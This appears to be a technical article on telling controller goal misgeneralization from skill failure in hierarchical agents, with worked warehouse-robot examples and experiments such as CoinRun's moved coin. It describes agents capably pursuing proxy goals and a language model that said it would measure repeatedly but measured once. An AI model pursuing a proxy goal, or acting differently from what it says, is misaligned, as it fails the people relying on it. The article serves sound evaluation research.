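# Experiments that tell controller misgeneralization from skill failure in hierarchical agents

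## Two-level agents and two ways to fail in new conditions

A hierarchical agent is a robot or computer program that makes decisions at two levels. The upper level, the controller, chooses what to do next in coarse terms, such as walking to a parcel. The lower level consists of skills. Each skill carries out one of the controller's choices through many small actions, then returns control. Engineers build agents this way because long tasks are hard to learn in small steps. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person in New York who must learn, one joint movement at a time, to reduce the distance to Paris. That person may well get stuck in the easternmost corner of a room, because the subway to the airport can lead away from Paris first. With two levels, the controller makes a short sequence of large decisions,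 and each skill solves a small problem.

The division also means the agent can fail in two ways when conditions change between training and use (distribution shift). The controller may use working skills to pursue the wrong goal, or a skill may stop working while the controller still chooses well. The task fails in both cases, so a success rate doesn't distinguish them.

### Skills as options

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical reward, has a standard description of a skill. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, called it an option and gave it these parts:

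- a start set *I* (their term is "initiation set"), which contains the states in which the agent may begin the option;
- a policy *π*, which gives the probability of each elementary action in each state while the option runs;
- a termination rule *β*, which gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there.

One of their examples is an option for opening a door. Its start set contains the states with a door, its policy is to reach for, grasp and turn the knob, and its termination rule ends the option when the door is open. Another example is a mobile robot docking with its battery charger. This option can start only where the charger is in sight, and *β* equals 1 both when the robot has docked and when it has strayed out of sight of the charger.

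So an option can end without having worked. Sutton and colleagues also wanted options that give up after a certain time, and for these they let the policy and the termination rule depend on everything since the option began, rather than on the current state alone. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a dissertation on robot planning, points out that a skill may stop because it succeeded, timed out or ran into a failure, and that stopping alone doesn't show which. The start set doesn't guarantee success either. It defines where the agent may begin the option, and a carelessly chosen set can include states from which the policy usually fails.

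Above the options sits a second policy, which Sutton and colleagues write *µ* and Henaff and colleagues call the controller. In the current state it selects one of the options whose start set contains that state. The option then picks every elementary action until *β* stops it, say *k* steps later, and only then does *µ* select again, from whatever state the option has left behind. The usual name for this loop is call-and-return. (Sutton and colleagues also showed that an agent can do better by interrupting an option partway. Under plain call-and-return the controller waits.)

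The loop makes the cause of a failure easier to find, because an episode of several hundred motor commands may contain only four or five choices by the controller. But it does not separate the levels completely, because each of those choices starts from a state that an earlier skill produced. If a pick-up skill leaves the parcel dangling from one finger, whichever skill comes next may be bound to fail, and the controller then has no good choice even though it has made no mistake.

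The definition does not specify how the skills and controller are made. Quartey points out that a skill can be a hand-written motion routine, a motion planner or a learned policy. Henaff and colleagues list several ways of obtaining both levels: fixing the skills and learning only the controller, training skills to reach chosen goal states, or training everything together from the task reward alone. Training everything together makes failures harder to diagnose, because a skill that never had its own task cannot clearly fail at one. Henaff and colleagues' own system gives each skill a separate reward, which can be used to score that skill.

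### A language model as the controller

Many recent robots use a language model as *µ*. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, SayCan, built for a mobile robot in a kitchen. Each skill has a short description, such as "pick up the apple". The language model scores each description as a next step towards the user's instruction, and a learned value function estimates how likely each skill is to succeed from the current state. SayCan multiplies the two numbers, runs the skill with the highest product, and adds that skill's description to the model's prompt. It repeats this process until the model chooses "done".

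SayCan's skills have all the parts of an option. Their policies include an explicit action for terminating. The value function serves as a start set, except that it grades states instead of admitting or excluding them. For example, every "pick up" skill gets a low value when the robot is driving through an empty space. The interface, the form in which the controller's choice reaches the skill, differs from the textbook case. It is an index into a list of skills in Henaff and colleagues' system and a sentence in SayCan.

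In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) gave language models a library of 78 coded skills for the dungeon game NetHack. They explicitly described the model as the policy over options, working by call-and-return. A skill stops when its job is done or when something unexpected happens, such as a loss of health. Every skill's start set contains all possible histories, so the definition lets the model call a skill in situations where that skill cannot work.

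Some systems keep the two levels further apart. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (Galanti, Shah and Dao, 2026) describes Pigey, a robot system in which a vision-language model reads the user's instruction and looks at the scene. The model then passes a short subgoal, such as "put the red cup on the plate", to one of two motor systems with frozen weights. The motor system pursues the subgoal and returns control, but it never receives the original instruction. If the robot misreads "everything except the cup", the vision-language model must have made the mistake. Galanti and colleagues contrast this with a single network that perceives, plans and moves all at once, where it is unclear after a failure what was missing.

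The survey *Physical AI* (2026) states that every approach of this kind depends on available skills, valid conditions for executing them, and completion the system can observe. The first two correspond closely to a set of options and their start sets. Observable completion requires more than *β*, because the controller must detect whether the skill worked as well as whether it has stopped.

### The coin at the end of the level

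The best-known demonstration that an agent can stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal uses no hierarchy. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left of each level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, the experimenters put it in a random reachable spot.

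The agent generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, dodging enemies and clearing obstacles as before. Its behaviour fitted "move right" better than "get the coin", and both goals would have earned the same reward during training.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible. In CoinRun, a capability failure means that the agent dies or gets stuck. They also illustrate the contrast with two policies in a simple maze. One goes reliably to the square where the goal used to be. The other has memorised a route from the old starting square and wanders aimlessly once the start moves. Both would score badly, but for different reasons. Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for the distinction, but the informal version has spread more widely. They credit Hubinger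 and colleagues (2019) and Mikulik (2019) as perhaps the first to draw the distinction explicitly.

The moved coin is still the standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain how an AI model can draw the wrong general lesson from its training. Research has since grown in scale. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, to examine whether knowing the pipeline is enough to predict what the agent will pursue.

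The diagnosis was unusually easy in CoinRun because anyone watching the agent make the mistake could also see that its skills, running and jumping, still worked. This is seldom so easy to see in a robot with a separate controller and a dozen skills. The CoinRun agent is also a single network, so nobody had to work out which level had failed. In a hierarchical agent, the counterpart of the coin result is controller misgeneralization, in which the controller, after the shift, coherently steers working skills towards a proxy goal even though those skills could have achieved the intended one. The lower-level counterpart of getting stuck is skill failure, in which the controller properly calls a skill from a state where it should work, but the skill does not do what the call asked for.

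### Why the cause decides the repair

Trying to make an agent better at everything because its score is low can backfire, and Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explain why in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. Their example is an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model predicts the state that follows an action, and a reward model scores the states along the way. The agent compares many possible plans and follows the one with the highest predicted reward.

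If the agent fails in new conditions because its predictions are poor, a better transition model should help. But if the reward model systematically gives the wrong outcomes higher scores, a better transition model may make matters worse, because the agent will plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues report no experiment on this, but their conclusion is hard to avoid given how such an agent works.

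Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal is more dangerous than an incapable one, because it can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while the incapable agent risks only accidents. But an accident may also be serious when a robot carries heavy things near people. The cause of a failure is worth finding whichever kind is more dangerous.

Some evidence from robots suggests that the repair has to match the fault. Galanti and colleagues argue that if a policy cannot handle negation or keep track of its progress, one more demonstration of a scene will not teach it to. They kept a motor policy's learned weights fixed and changed only how the rest of the system called it. On LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark of altered manipulation tasks, average success rose from 12.8% to 53.3%. In simulation, however, the planner could also use hand-built grasping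 and placing tools that the policy on its own did not have, so some of the gain may come from different skills rather than better choices.

### Two robots with the same score

Suppose a delivery robot works in a warehouse. For each parcel, its controller makes four skill calls: walk to the parcel, pick it up, walk to a dock, and put it down. In the third call, the controller also specifies which dock. The intended goal is to take the parcel to the dock printed on its label. During training, the printed dock was always the nearest one, so "take it to the nearest dock" was a perfect proxy goal, meaning a different goal that called for the same behaviour. Then the warehouse changes its labelling, and the printed dock is no longer the nearest.

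Suppose two such robots, A and B, perform equally well at the end of training. Each skill succeeds on 97% of calls, so if successes at the four steps are independent, each robot delivers 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, of its parcels correctly. After the change, they behave as follows.

| After the shift | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Controller names the printed dock | 12% | 100% |
| Walk to parcel succeeds | 97% | 97% |
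| Pick up succeeds | 97% | 97% |
| Walk to the named dock succeeds | 97% | 11.6% |
| Put down succeeds | 97% | 97% |
| **Correct deliveries** | **10.6%** | **10.6%** |

Robot A's controller chooses the right dock for 12% of parcels and the nearest dock for the other 88%. A correct delivery requires the right choice and four skills that each work 97% of the time, so Robot A's success rate is 0.12 × 0.97⁴, or about 10.6%. Robot B's controller always chooses the right dock, but its walk-to-dock skill now works only 11.6% of the time. Its other three skills still work 97% of the time, so its success rate is 0.97³ × 0.116, which is also about 10.6%.

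The robots need different fixes. Retraining B's walk-to-dock skill until it works 97% of the time again would bring B's correct deliveries back to 88.5%. Making all four of A's skills perfect would raise its correct deliveries only from 10.6% to 12%, while the share of parcels it sets down neatly at the wrong dock would rise from 77.9% to 88%. Most of the improvement would go into wrong deliveries, which is the kind of outcome Ngo and colleagues warn about.

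An operator who knows only that correct deliveries have fallen from 88.5% to 10.6% cannot tell which of these repairs to make. Checking where the parcels ended up might help if B's were scattered in the aisles. But B's walk-to-dock skill was also trained only on trips to the nearest dock, so it may go there whichever dock the controller names. B's parcels would then pile up at the same wrong dock as A's. Counting and locating parcels may therefore not show which robot has the bad controller, and the operator would have to intervene on the robots to find out.

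## What it takes to blame the controller

To show that the fault lies with Robot A's controller, the operator has to establish four claims about what happens after the shift:

1. The skills still work. Each one does what the controller called it to do, as long as it starts from a state where it should work.
2. Some sequence of the available skills would achieve the intended goal.
3. The sequence that the controller chooses does not achieve it.
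4. The controller's choices fit a proxy goal better than they fit noise.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Working skills don't guarantee that a successful sequence exists. The warehouse might have a new gate that no skill can open, or one skill might leave the robot in a position from which the next cannot start. The agent then fails even though its skills work and the controller made no bad choice. If a successful sequence does exist, the controller may still miss it for reasons other than a rival goal, such as choosing at random.

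Physical skills sometimes fail even when nothing is wrong, so "would achieve" has to refer to a success rate. The controller is to blame only if the best available sequence of skills succeeds clearly more often than the controller's own choices.

### Capable of one goal, consistent with another

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralization in terms of capability and consistency. A model is capable of a task in some setting if it can be tuned to do the task well there quickly, relative to learning the task from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or a little extra training. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model already does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a test setting is capable of the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with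 the intended one. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

An experimenter can apply this to a hierarchical agent by treating the sequence of skill calls as the behaviour and tuning only the controller. If a few corrected examples teach the controller to name the printed dock and deliveries recover, the skills were capable all along, because their weights have not changed. If the tuning had changed both levels, the recovery would not show which one had been at fault.

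Shah and colleagues describe an agent that pursued a different goal from the intended one. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, steering around obstacles as well as before while its reward became more and more negative. It did far worse than a random policy, which is evidence of a different goal because a controller that had merely become incompetent should score about as well as random choice. When the experimenters instead flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they class as a capability failure.

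More than one wrong goal can fit the definition. Shah and colleagues describe a flight-booking assistant that learns how much a customer minds cost, stops and night flights. The customer's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain her past bookings equally well and make the assistant prefer expensive night flights. Many other weights would fit too. Similarly, a controller that always names the nearest dock might be minimising distance or travel time. The operator needs to show that some proxy goal explains the choices, but not which of several similar goals describes them best.

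Good performance in training cannot show which goal the controller learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training environment but diverge elsewhere. It proves that if training may produce any capable agent that does well on the training goal, it may produce one that pursues the other goal and fails where the two diverge. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens, but it means that evidence about the controller's goal has to come from episodes in which the two goals require different choices.

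### Comparing a goal with a reflex

Langosco and colleagues use a different test, which doesn't require the agent to be capable of the intended goal. The test comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which compares two ways of describing the same behaviour. A "device" is a table of reflexes that gives the probability of each action for each thing the system might sense. An "agent" has a goal and usually takes the best action for it, with some rate of error.

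Write *τ* for the observed trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions. The calculation averages the probability of *τ* over all candidate goals *R*, and separately over all candidate devices *d*, weighting each by its prior probability *η*:

*p*_agt(*τ*) = Σ_R *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*)

*p*_dev(*τ*) = Σ_d *p*(*τ* | *d*) *η*(*d*)

These averages are the agent mixture and the device mixture. Langosco and colleagues define a policy as undergoing goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and *p*_agt(*τ*) exceeds *p*_dev(*τ*) on average.

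They tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. Every accessible square was a possible goal with equal prior weight, and a device could sense only the type of cell directly ahead. Their results are negative log-likelihoods, so lower numbers mean a better fit, and a difference of 1 is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

| Trajectory | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
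| Goal in its training position, reached | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, policy wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, policy reaches it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The trajectory that goes to the old position is about 8 million times more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. The wandering trajectory fits both mixtures badly, though it fits the device mixture slightly better. The policy that succeeds everywhere also counts as an agent, so the low test reward is needed as well to tell a wrong goal from a right one.

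This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because Langosco and colleagues generated the trajectories by rule, using shortest paths for the goal-directed cases and random steps for the wandering one. The table therefore shows only that the formula sorts clear examples written to illustrate the distinction. They also admit that the method does not scale, because a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and the computation quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues also used only small gridworlds in their own tests.

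The calculation becomes much easier when the trajectory is a list of skill choices. Suppose a controller picks one of five docks for each of 25 parcels. The nearest dock is never the printed one, and the controller names the nearest 22 times and the printed one 3 times. Orseau and colleagues give a formula for the probability of such a record under one goal when the error rate is unknown. With *k* options, one best option each time, *T* choices and *m* misses, it is

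*P* = (1/(*k* − 1))^*m* × 1/(*T* + 1) × 1/C(*T*, *m*),

where C(*T*, *m*) is the number of ways to place *m* misses among *T* choices. The negative log-likelihood is 15.2 for "nearest dock" and 41.5 for "printed dock". Choosing uniformly at random gives 40.2. The proxy goal therefore makes the record nearly 80 billion times more probable than random choice does, and the intended goal fits worse than random choice. An investigator who had started with 100 equally likely candidate goals would add ln 100, or 4.6, to the proxy's score, which would change nothing here.

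This calculation should exclude the motor commands. Otherwise, a poor walking skill could make the robot's path look random even though the controller selected the same dock every time.

A goal is harder to tell from a reflex at the level of skill choices. "Name the nearest dock" is a goal, but it is also a one-line rule that a device could follow. Orseau and colleagues tested a similar case, a system that turned whenever it faced a wall. It seemed to want to avoid walls, but the device mixture fit its behavior better, scoring 20.09 against the agent mixture's 45.55. The distinction hardly matters for a repair, because the controller names the wrong dock either way, so the fourth claim compares the proxy goal with noise and not with every possible reflex. It matters more for predicting what the controller will do next. A controller that takes a detour when something blocks the way to the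 nearest dock is behaving as if it had a goal, and a fixed rule may not produce that detour.

A controller can also change goals partway. Orseau and colleagues moved their system towards one coloured balloon and then towards another. An agent model with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, worse than the device mixture's 64.5 (lower is better), but one that allowed occasional switches scored 30.3. A controller that alternates between two proxies could therefore be mistaken for a confused one if the agent model assumes a single fixed goal.

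Researchers often use simpler measures. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks whether low scores come from a proxy goal by measuring how much proxy reward the policy earns and how well it does on levels where the proxy and intended goals agree. A policy that does well on both measures has kept its abilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) measures the share of an agent's actions that are optimal and how random its choices are. Its agent made worse and less consistent choices on larger and more cluttered grids, although the task was still to reach the goal. A fair test should therefore compare episodes of similar difficulty, because otherwise the effects of difficulty may be mistaken for a change of goal.

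Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to all such measures. They argue that goal-directedness is not objective and that a score reflects only how well a formal model fits the system it describes. Orseau and colleagues would largely accept this, since they call their own probability subjective. The objection is a good reason not to say that the controller really wants the nearest dock. But the fourth claim needs only a comparison of fit. An investigator can write down the candidate goals and the noise model before the test, then check which goal best predicts the next 25 choices.

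### When every skill succeeds and the task still fails

In *VisualPredicator*, Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways a plan made of skills can fail. A plan is infeasible if one of its skills fails to execute. It is "not satisficing" if every skill executes but the goal remains unmet. Their system plans over ready-made motor skills and learns when each skill is usable and what it changes. They assume that the robot can tell whether a skill succeeded when it ends.

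An infeasible plan may reflect the controller's choices rather than a skill failure, for example if the controller called "place the block" when the gripper was empty. Liang and colleagues use failed calls to improve the upper level, so their system learns when a skill is usable and leaves the skills themselves unchanged. A plan that is not satisficing is also insufficient evidence of controller misgeneralization, because the planner may have the right goal but be mistaken about what its skills do. Liang and colleagues' planner always receives the intended goal, so a wrong goal cannot explain its unsuccessful plans. When every skill succeeds but the goal is unmet, the operator has good evidence that the skills worked on that occasion and that the controller's choices were not enough to reach the goal. The operator still doesn't know whether a better sequence was available or whether a proxy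 goal explains the choices.

For the question of what was available, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, offer a practical calculation. They measure how well a model performs each part of a task on its own, and simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. Their score is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with present abilities − random performance).

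A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than random choice. Applied to skill success rates, the formula separates the two warehouse robots. B scores 1 because its controller performs as well as the damaged skill allows. With five docks, A scores about −0.10, slightly worse than choosing docks at random.

Everitt and colleagues tested language models in a simulated world of blocks in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. The models estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but took significantly fewer measurements when it was the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once.

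A low score does not reveal a proxy goal. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained the models to keep outputs short and finish promptly, which would discourage careful measurement. Favouring short outputs and quick completion might amount to a proxy goal, but the score measures only progress towards the goal in the prompt. They also warn that a low score may reflect poor planning if a model fails to identify how the parts of a task fit together. Likewise, a controller with the right goal might score low because it planned poorly and put its skills in the wrong order.

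### Hard cases

Sometimes a controller avoids the right skill because it has learned that the skill is unreliable. SayCan, the kitchen robot, does this by design, since it multiplies a skill's usefulness by its estimated chance of success. It would pass over a skill with a usefulness of 0.6 and a 0.2 chance of success (a score of 0.12) for one with a usefulness of 0.2 and a 0.9 chance (0.18). If the estimate is accurate, the skill needs fixing. If the skill has since improved, the controller may be avoiding it because of an outdated estimate rather than a proxy goal. The experimenter can correct the estimate and see whether the controller's choices change. If they don't, a proxy goal becomes more plausible.

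A controller may also request a subgoal that no skill can reach. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that generate target states while planning and then try to reach them. Most of these agents accepted every target they generated, including impossible ones. Adding a component that rejects targets it estimates to be infeasible significantly improved performance in several kinds of planning agent. A skill that cannot reach an impossible target has not failed, because it was not properly called. The mistake is the controller's, but it usually comes from poor information about what is possible. The verdict changes if the controller keeps requesting a place because the goal used to be there, even though the place is now unreachable. Those requests fit a proxy goal, and it is then worth testing whether the skills could have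 reached the intended one.

Misperception can look like a wrong goal. If the controller reads an 8 on a label as a 3, it will send the parcel to dock 3, which is the right choice given what it saw. The experimenter can test for this by supplying the dock number as text. If the choices become correct, the goal was sound. The result is harder to interpret when the controller never learned to use labels because the nearest dock was always correct in training. It then both lacks an ability and follows a proxy, and it may lack the ability because it follows the proxy. Shah and colleagues' sphere experiment is less open to this doubt, because the agent's observations included its past reward, which gave it the information it needed to notice that it was visiting the spheres in the wrong order.

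This reasoning risks excusing everything, since some false belief would justify almost any choice. A proposed misperception should therefore predict further errors. If the controller confuses 8 with 3, parcels for dock 8 should go to the wrong dock while parcels for dock 5 still arrive.

A controller that chooses at random can still have working skills, an available solution and a poor score, so only the comparison with noise rules out random choice. Comparing agents with devices is not enough. When Orseau and colleagues had a system take 100 random steps, the agent mixture scored 144.11 and the device mixture 141.64 (lower is better), which made "device" 92% probable. But a model that gives each of the four moves a probability of one quarter scores 138.6, better than either mixture. Short records are also risky, because with two docks and five parcels, a controller that chooses at random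 will name the nearest dock every time in 1 run out of 32.

The last case is a skill that pursues a proxy of its own. Suppose the CoinRun network is one of a dozen skills, named "go to the coin", but has really learned to go right. The controller correctly calls it, and it runs past the coin to the end of the level. This counts as skill failure because the skill did not do what the controller called it to do, even though the fault inside the skill is goal misgeneralization. An onlooker could easily blame the controller, as with Robot B's walking skill. So a check that the skills work has to compare each skill's result with what it was called to do, under the shifted conditions, rather than only test whether it moves well.

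The skill's own estimate of its success may not help. Langosco and colleagues examined the CoinRun network's critic, the part that estimates future reward. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not the coin was there, with no discernible difference between the two cases. A controller that relied on such an estimate would rate the skill highly at the end of the level even when the coin was somewhere else.

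### Levels that learned together

Someone could object that all this assumes a boundary between controller and skills that may not exist. When one training process shapes both levels from the task reward alone, nothing defines what skill 3 should do except how the two levels have come to use it. On this view, the question of which level failed has no answer.

Blaming the controller requires only a place to intervene, and the interface provides one. The experimenter can hold the skills fixed, send them different choices, and see whether the agent achieves the intended goal. If it does, a better sequence was available from those skills, however they came to be that way. Even if no skill was assigned a specific job, the experimenter can test a weaker form of the claim that the skills still work by checking, for example, whether skill 3 has the same effects after the shift as it had in training,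 from comparable states.

Parts of an agent that are trained together can have separate faults, and an experiment can tell them apart. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, the critic shares most of its visual processing with the actor, the part that chooses actions. The researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic gave its highest values near the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it got there, so the two parts had learned different proxies.

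The objection still has some force. If the levels have adapted to each other's peculiarities, a substitute controller may do badly even when the skills are sound. Sometimes retraining either level would restore the right behaviour. Blaming the controller then means only that its choices were wrong for the skills it had, and an engineer may still prefer to change the skills. And if the controller chooses one skill at the start and that skill runs for the whole episode, there may be no other choice that would have worked. If so, the controller can't be blamed, even if the agent as a whole is plainly pursuing the wrong goal.

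## Building a shift that changes the right choice but leaves the skills working

When the warehouse changed its labels, Robot A's controller needed to choose different docks, but walking and lifting were no harder than before. An experimenter can create this kind of shift on purpose by changing which choices are right while keeping the skills reliable. If performance then collapses, the skills are probably not the cause.

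### When two goals call for different behaviour

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues give exact definitions for this kind of shift. They call each complete set-up of an environment a level, as in a video game. (These game levels have nothing to do with the two levels of a hierarchical agent.) Write *V*(*π*, *θ*) for the average return that policy *π* earns in game level *θ* under the intended goal, where the return is the total reward with later rewards counting slightly less. The definitions are then:

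- A game level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal also has the highest possible *V*.
- A game level is *C*-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal has a *V* more than *C* below the highest possible.
- A proxy-distinguishing shift goes from training conditions in which a share *α* of game levels are *C*-distinguishing to test conditions in which a larger share *β* are. All the other game levels, before and after, are non-distinguishing.

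Their main interest is in shifts where *α* is close to 0 and *β* is close to 1.

Suppose a correct delivery in the warehouse earns 1, anything else earns 0, and the printed dock is not the nearest. The best controller for Robot A's skills earns 0.885 on average, while a controller that always names the nearest dock earns 0. The episode is therefore *C*-distinguishing for any *C* below 0.885. This calculation compares controllers with the skills held fixed, whereas the paper compares whole policies because its agents have no separate skills.

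Because of the word "some", useless test episodes can meet the second definition. In one of the paper's environments, a mouse is in a maze where the intended goal is to reach a piece of cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. If walls seal off the corner, no policy can earn any proxy reward, so every policy is tied for best on the proxy. Some of these policies avoid the cheese, so the level counts as distinguishing. But a mouse that wants the corner and can't get there might do anything, including eat the cheese. A diagnostic test needs episodes in which every policy that is best for the proxy does badly at the intended goal. In the warehouse, this rules out layouts where the printed dock is tied with another dock for nearest.

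Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within *ε* of the best. If *α* is no larger than *ε*, training could accept at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in the test conditions but falls more than *βC* short of the best return for the intended goal there.

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses no return on non-distinguishing game levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Distinguishing levels make up a share *α* of training, so the average loss is at most *α*. For example, if 1% of training parcels have a printed dock that isn't the nearest, a controller that ignores labels and always picks the nearest dock loses at most one percentage point of average return.

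The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and training may well find a better one. Still, an operator can't rule out controller misgeneralization just because the training data contained a few counterexamples to the proxy.

### A condition on the skills

Nothing in these definitions stops the skills from breaking. A shift could relabel the parcels and flood the floor at the same time, and it would still be proxy-distinguishing. A test of a hierarchical agent needs a further condition, which extends the definition and does not come from the paper. For each skill *o*, let *q*_train(*o*) be its success rate when called during training and *q*_test(*o*) its success rate when called after the shift, counting only calls from states where it should work. The shift is skill-preserving, with margin *δ*, if

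|*q*_test(*o*) − *q*_train(*o*)| ≤ *δ* for every skill *o*.

The experimenter should choose *δ* before the test, based partly on the length of the task. If each of Robot A's four skills drops from 97% to 95%, correct deliveries under a perfect controller fall from 88.5% to 81.5%, which is small compared with the fall to 10.6% that needs explaining. But in a task with 20 skill calls, the same two-point drop lowers the success rate from 54.4% to 35.8%, which someone could easily mistake for the effect of a bad controller.

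*q*_test has to cover the calls that a correct controller would make, which may differ from the calls the skill received in training. Robot B's walk-to-dock skill, for example, was trained only on trips to the nearest dock, so it fails when a correct controller calls for a farther one. The same change of labels preserves Robot A's skills but breaks one of Robot B's, so nobody can say that a shift preserves skills without testing it on the particular agent.

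A designer can reduce this problem by first training the skills separately, with calls to every dock, and then training the controller on parcels whose printed dock is always the nearest. The controller can then use nearness as a proxy for the printed dock, while the walking skill has already practised the trips that the test will require.

### Constructing the episodes

Building such a shift usually starts with a guess about the proxy. Langosco and colleagues guessed a different proxy for each environment. Their guesses included the right-hand end of the level, the upper-right corner of a maze and the colour yellow.

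An experimenter with no good guess about the proxy can search instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents against an adversary that searches for game levels with high regret, meaning the agent's return falls far below the best possible. The adversary needs no description of the proxy, and in most of their experiments it picked distinguishing levels more often than chance. A tester could run a similar search on a trained agent and look for what the worst episodes have in common. In a hierarchical agent, though, a broken skill also produces high regret, so the search should cover only conditions in which the skills pass their own tests.

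Searching for low scores instead of high regret would turn up many levels that can't be solved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the adversary minimise return in the cheese maze, and for most of the training mixtures they tried, around 80% of the levels it collected were unsolvable.

Once the experimenter suspects a proxy, they look for the feature that ties it to the intended goal. In the warehouse, this is the match between the dock on the label and the distances on the floor. The experimenter can break this match by reprinting labels or by moving docks. Reprinting is safer because it leaves every route unchanged.

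The experimenter then varies that feature and as little else as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with 122 game levels that had the same walls and the same starting square for the mouse, but different cheese positions. A map of the results shows blind spots: cheese positions where a particular policy does badly even though it copes with others. A test that moved the cheese to only one new place could miss them.

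Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way. That is good evidence that colour mattered more than shape to this agent. But this change is less suitable for testing a hierarchical agent's controller, because neither object had appeared in training. If the agent had a separate skill for picking up yellow lines, that skill might fail on both objects, and we would learn little about the controller.

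The last step is to confirm that a correct sequence of skills exists, which isn't guaranteed even in a simple maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues put a wall on each free square with a probability of 25%, without checking that the mouse could reach the cheese. About 18% of levels with cheese in the corner were unsolvable, compared with about 7% of those with cheese in a random position, because a corner is easier to block. A perfect mouse would therefore succeed about 82% of the time on the training type and 93% on the test type, and this difference could hide part of a real failure.

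For mazes with one goal, a shortest-path calculation finds the unsolvable cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also wrote a solver for a harder maze, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. With 3 of one object and 10 of the other, there are 6 orders for the scarcer object, 720 ordered selections of 3 from the more plentiful one, and 5 ways to interleave keys with chests so that the mouse always has a key when it reaches a chest. The solver compares all 21,600 resulting sequences and picks the best. The same method suits a hierarchical agent with skills such as "fetch key 2" and "open chest 7", provided the solver is also given the states from which each skill works.

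### What the skills can see

A shift that changes only one thing may still disrupt the skills if that thing appears in their inputs. Suppose the pick-up skill works from a camera image, and every parcel had a green label in training but has an orange one in the test. The colour doesn't affect how to lift a parcel, but the skill's neural network may have learned to locate parcels by the green label. If so, a shift meant to change only the controller's choice also breaks the skill.

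In Langosco and colleagues' version of the keys-and-chests maze, the game displays collected keys in the top-right corner of the screen. When the test levels contained many more keys, the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in this display. The extra keys were supposed to test what the agent would pursue, but they also changed the image it used to navigate.

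Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version gives the agent a stack of grids instead of a screen image. Separate grids mark the keys in the maze and the keys in the inventory, which should make the two harder to confuse. A designer of a hierarchical agent can go further and withhold information from the skills. The pick-up skill could receive an image with the label masked out, and the walking skill could receive a map and a destination but no view of the parcel. Pigey already withholds the user's instruction from its motor systems.

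Restricting a skill's inputs so that a feature can't reach it by any route prevents changes to that feature from disrupting the skill, but several other problems remain.

- The controller may send the skill a command it has rarely or never received, such as the number of a distant dock.
- The skill may start from unfamiliar places, because different earlier choices leave the robot somewhere else.
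- The physical work may change. A longer trip drains more battery, and a mask over the camera image makes no difference to that.
- The hidden feature may leak through another one. If orange labels come only on large boxes, the skill still meets a new kind of box.

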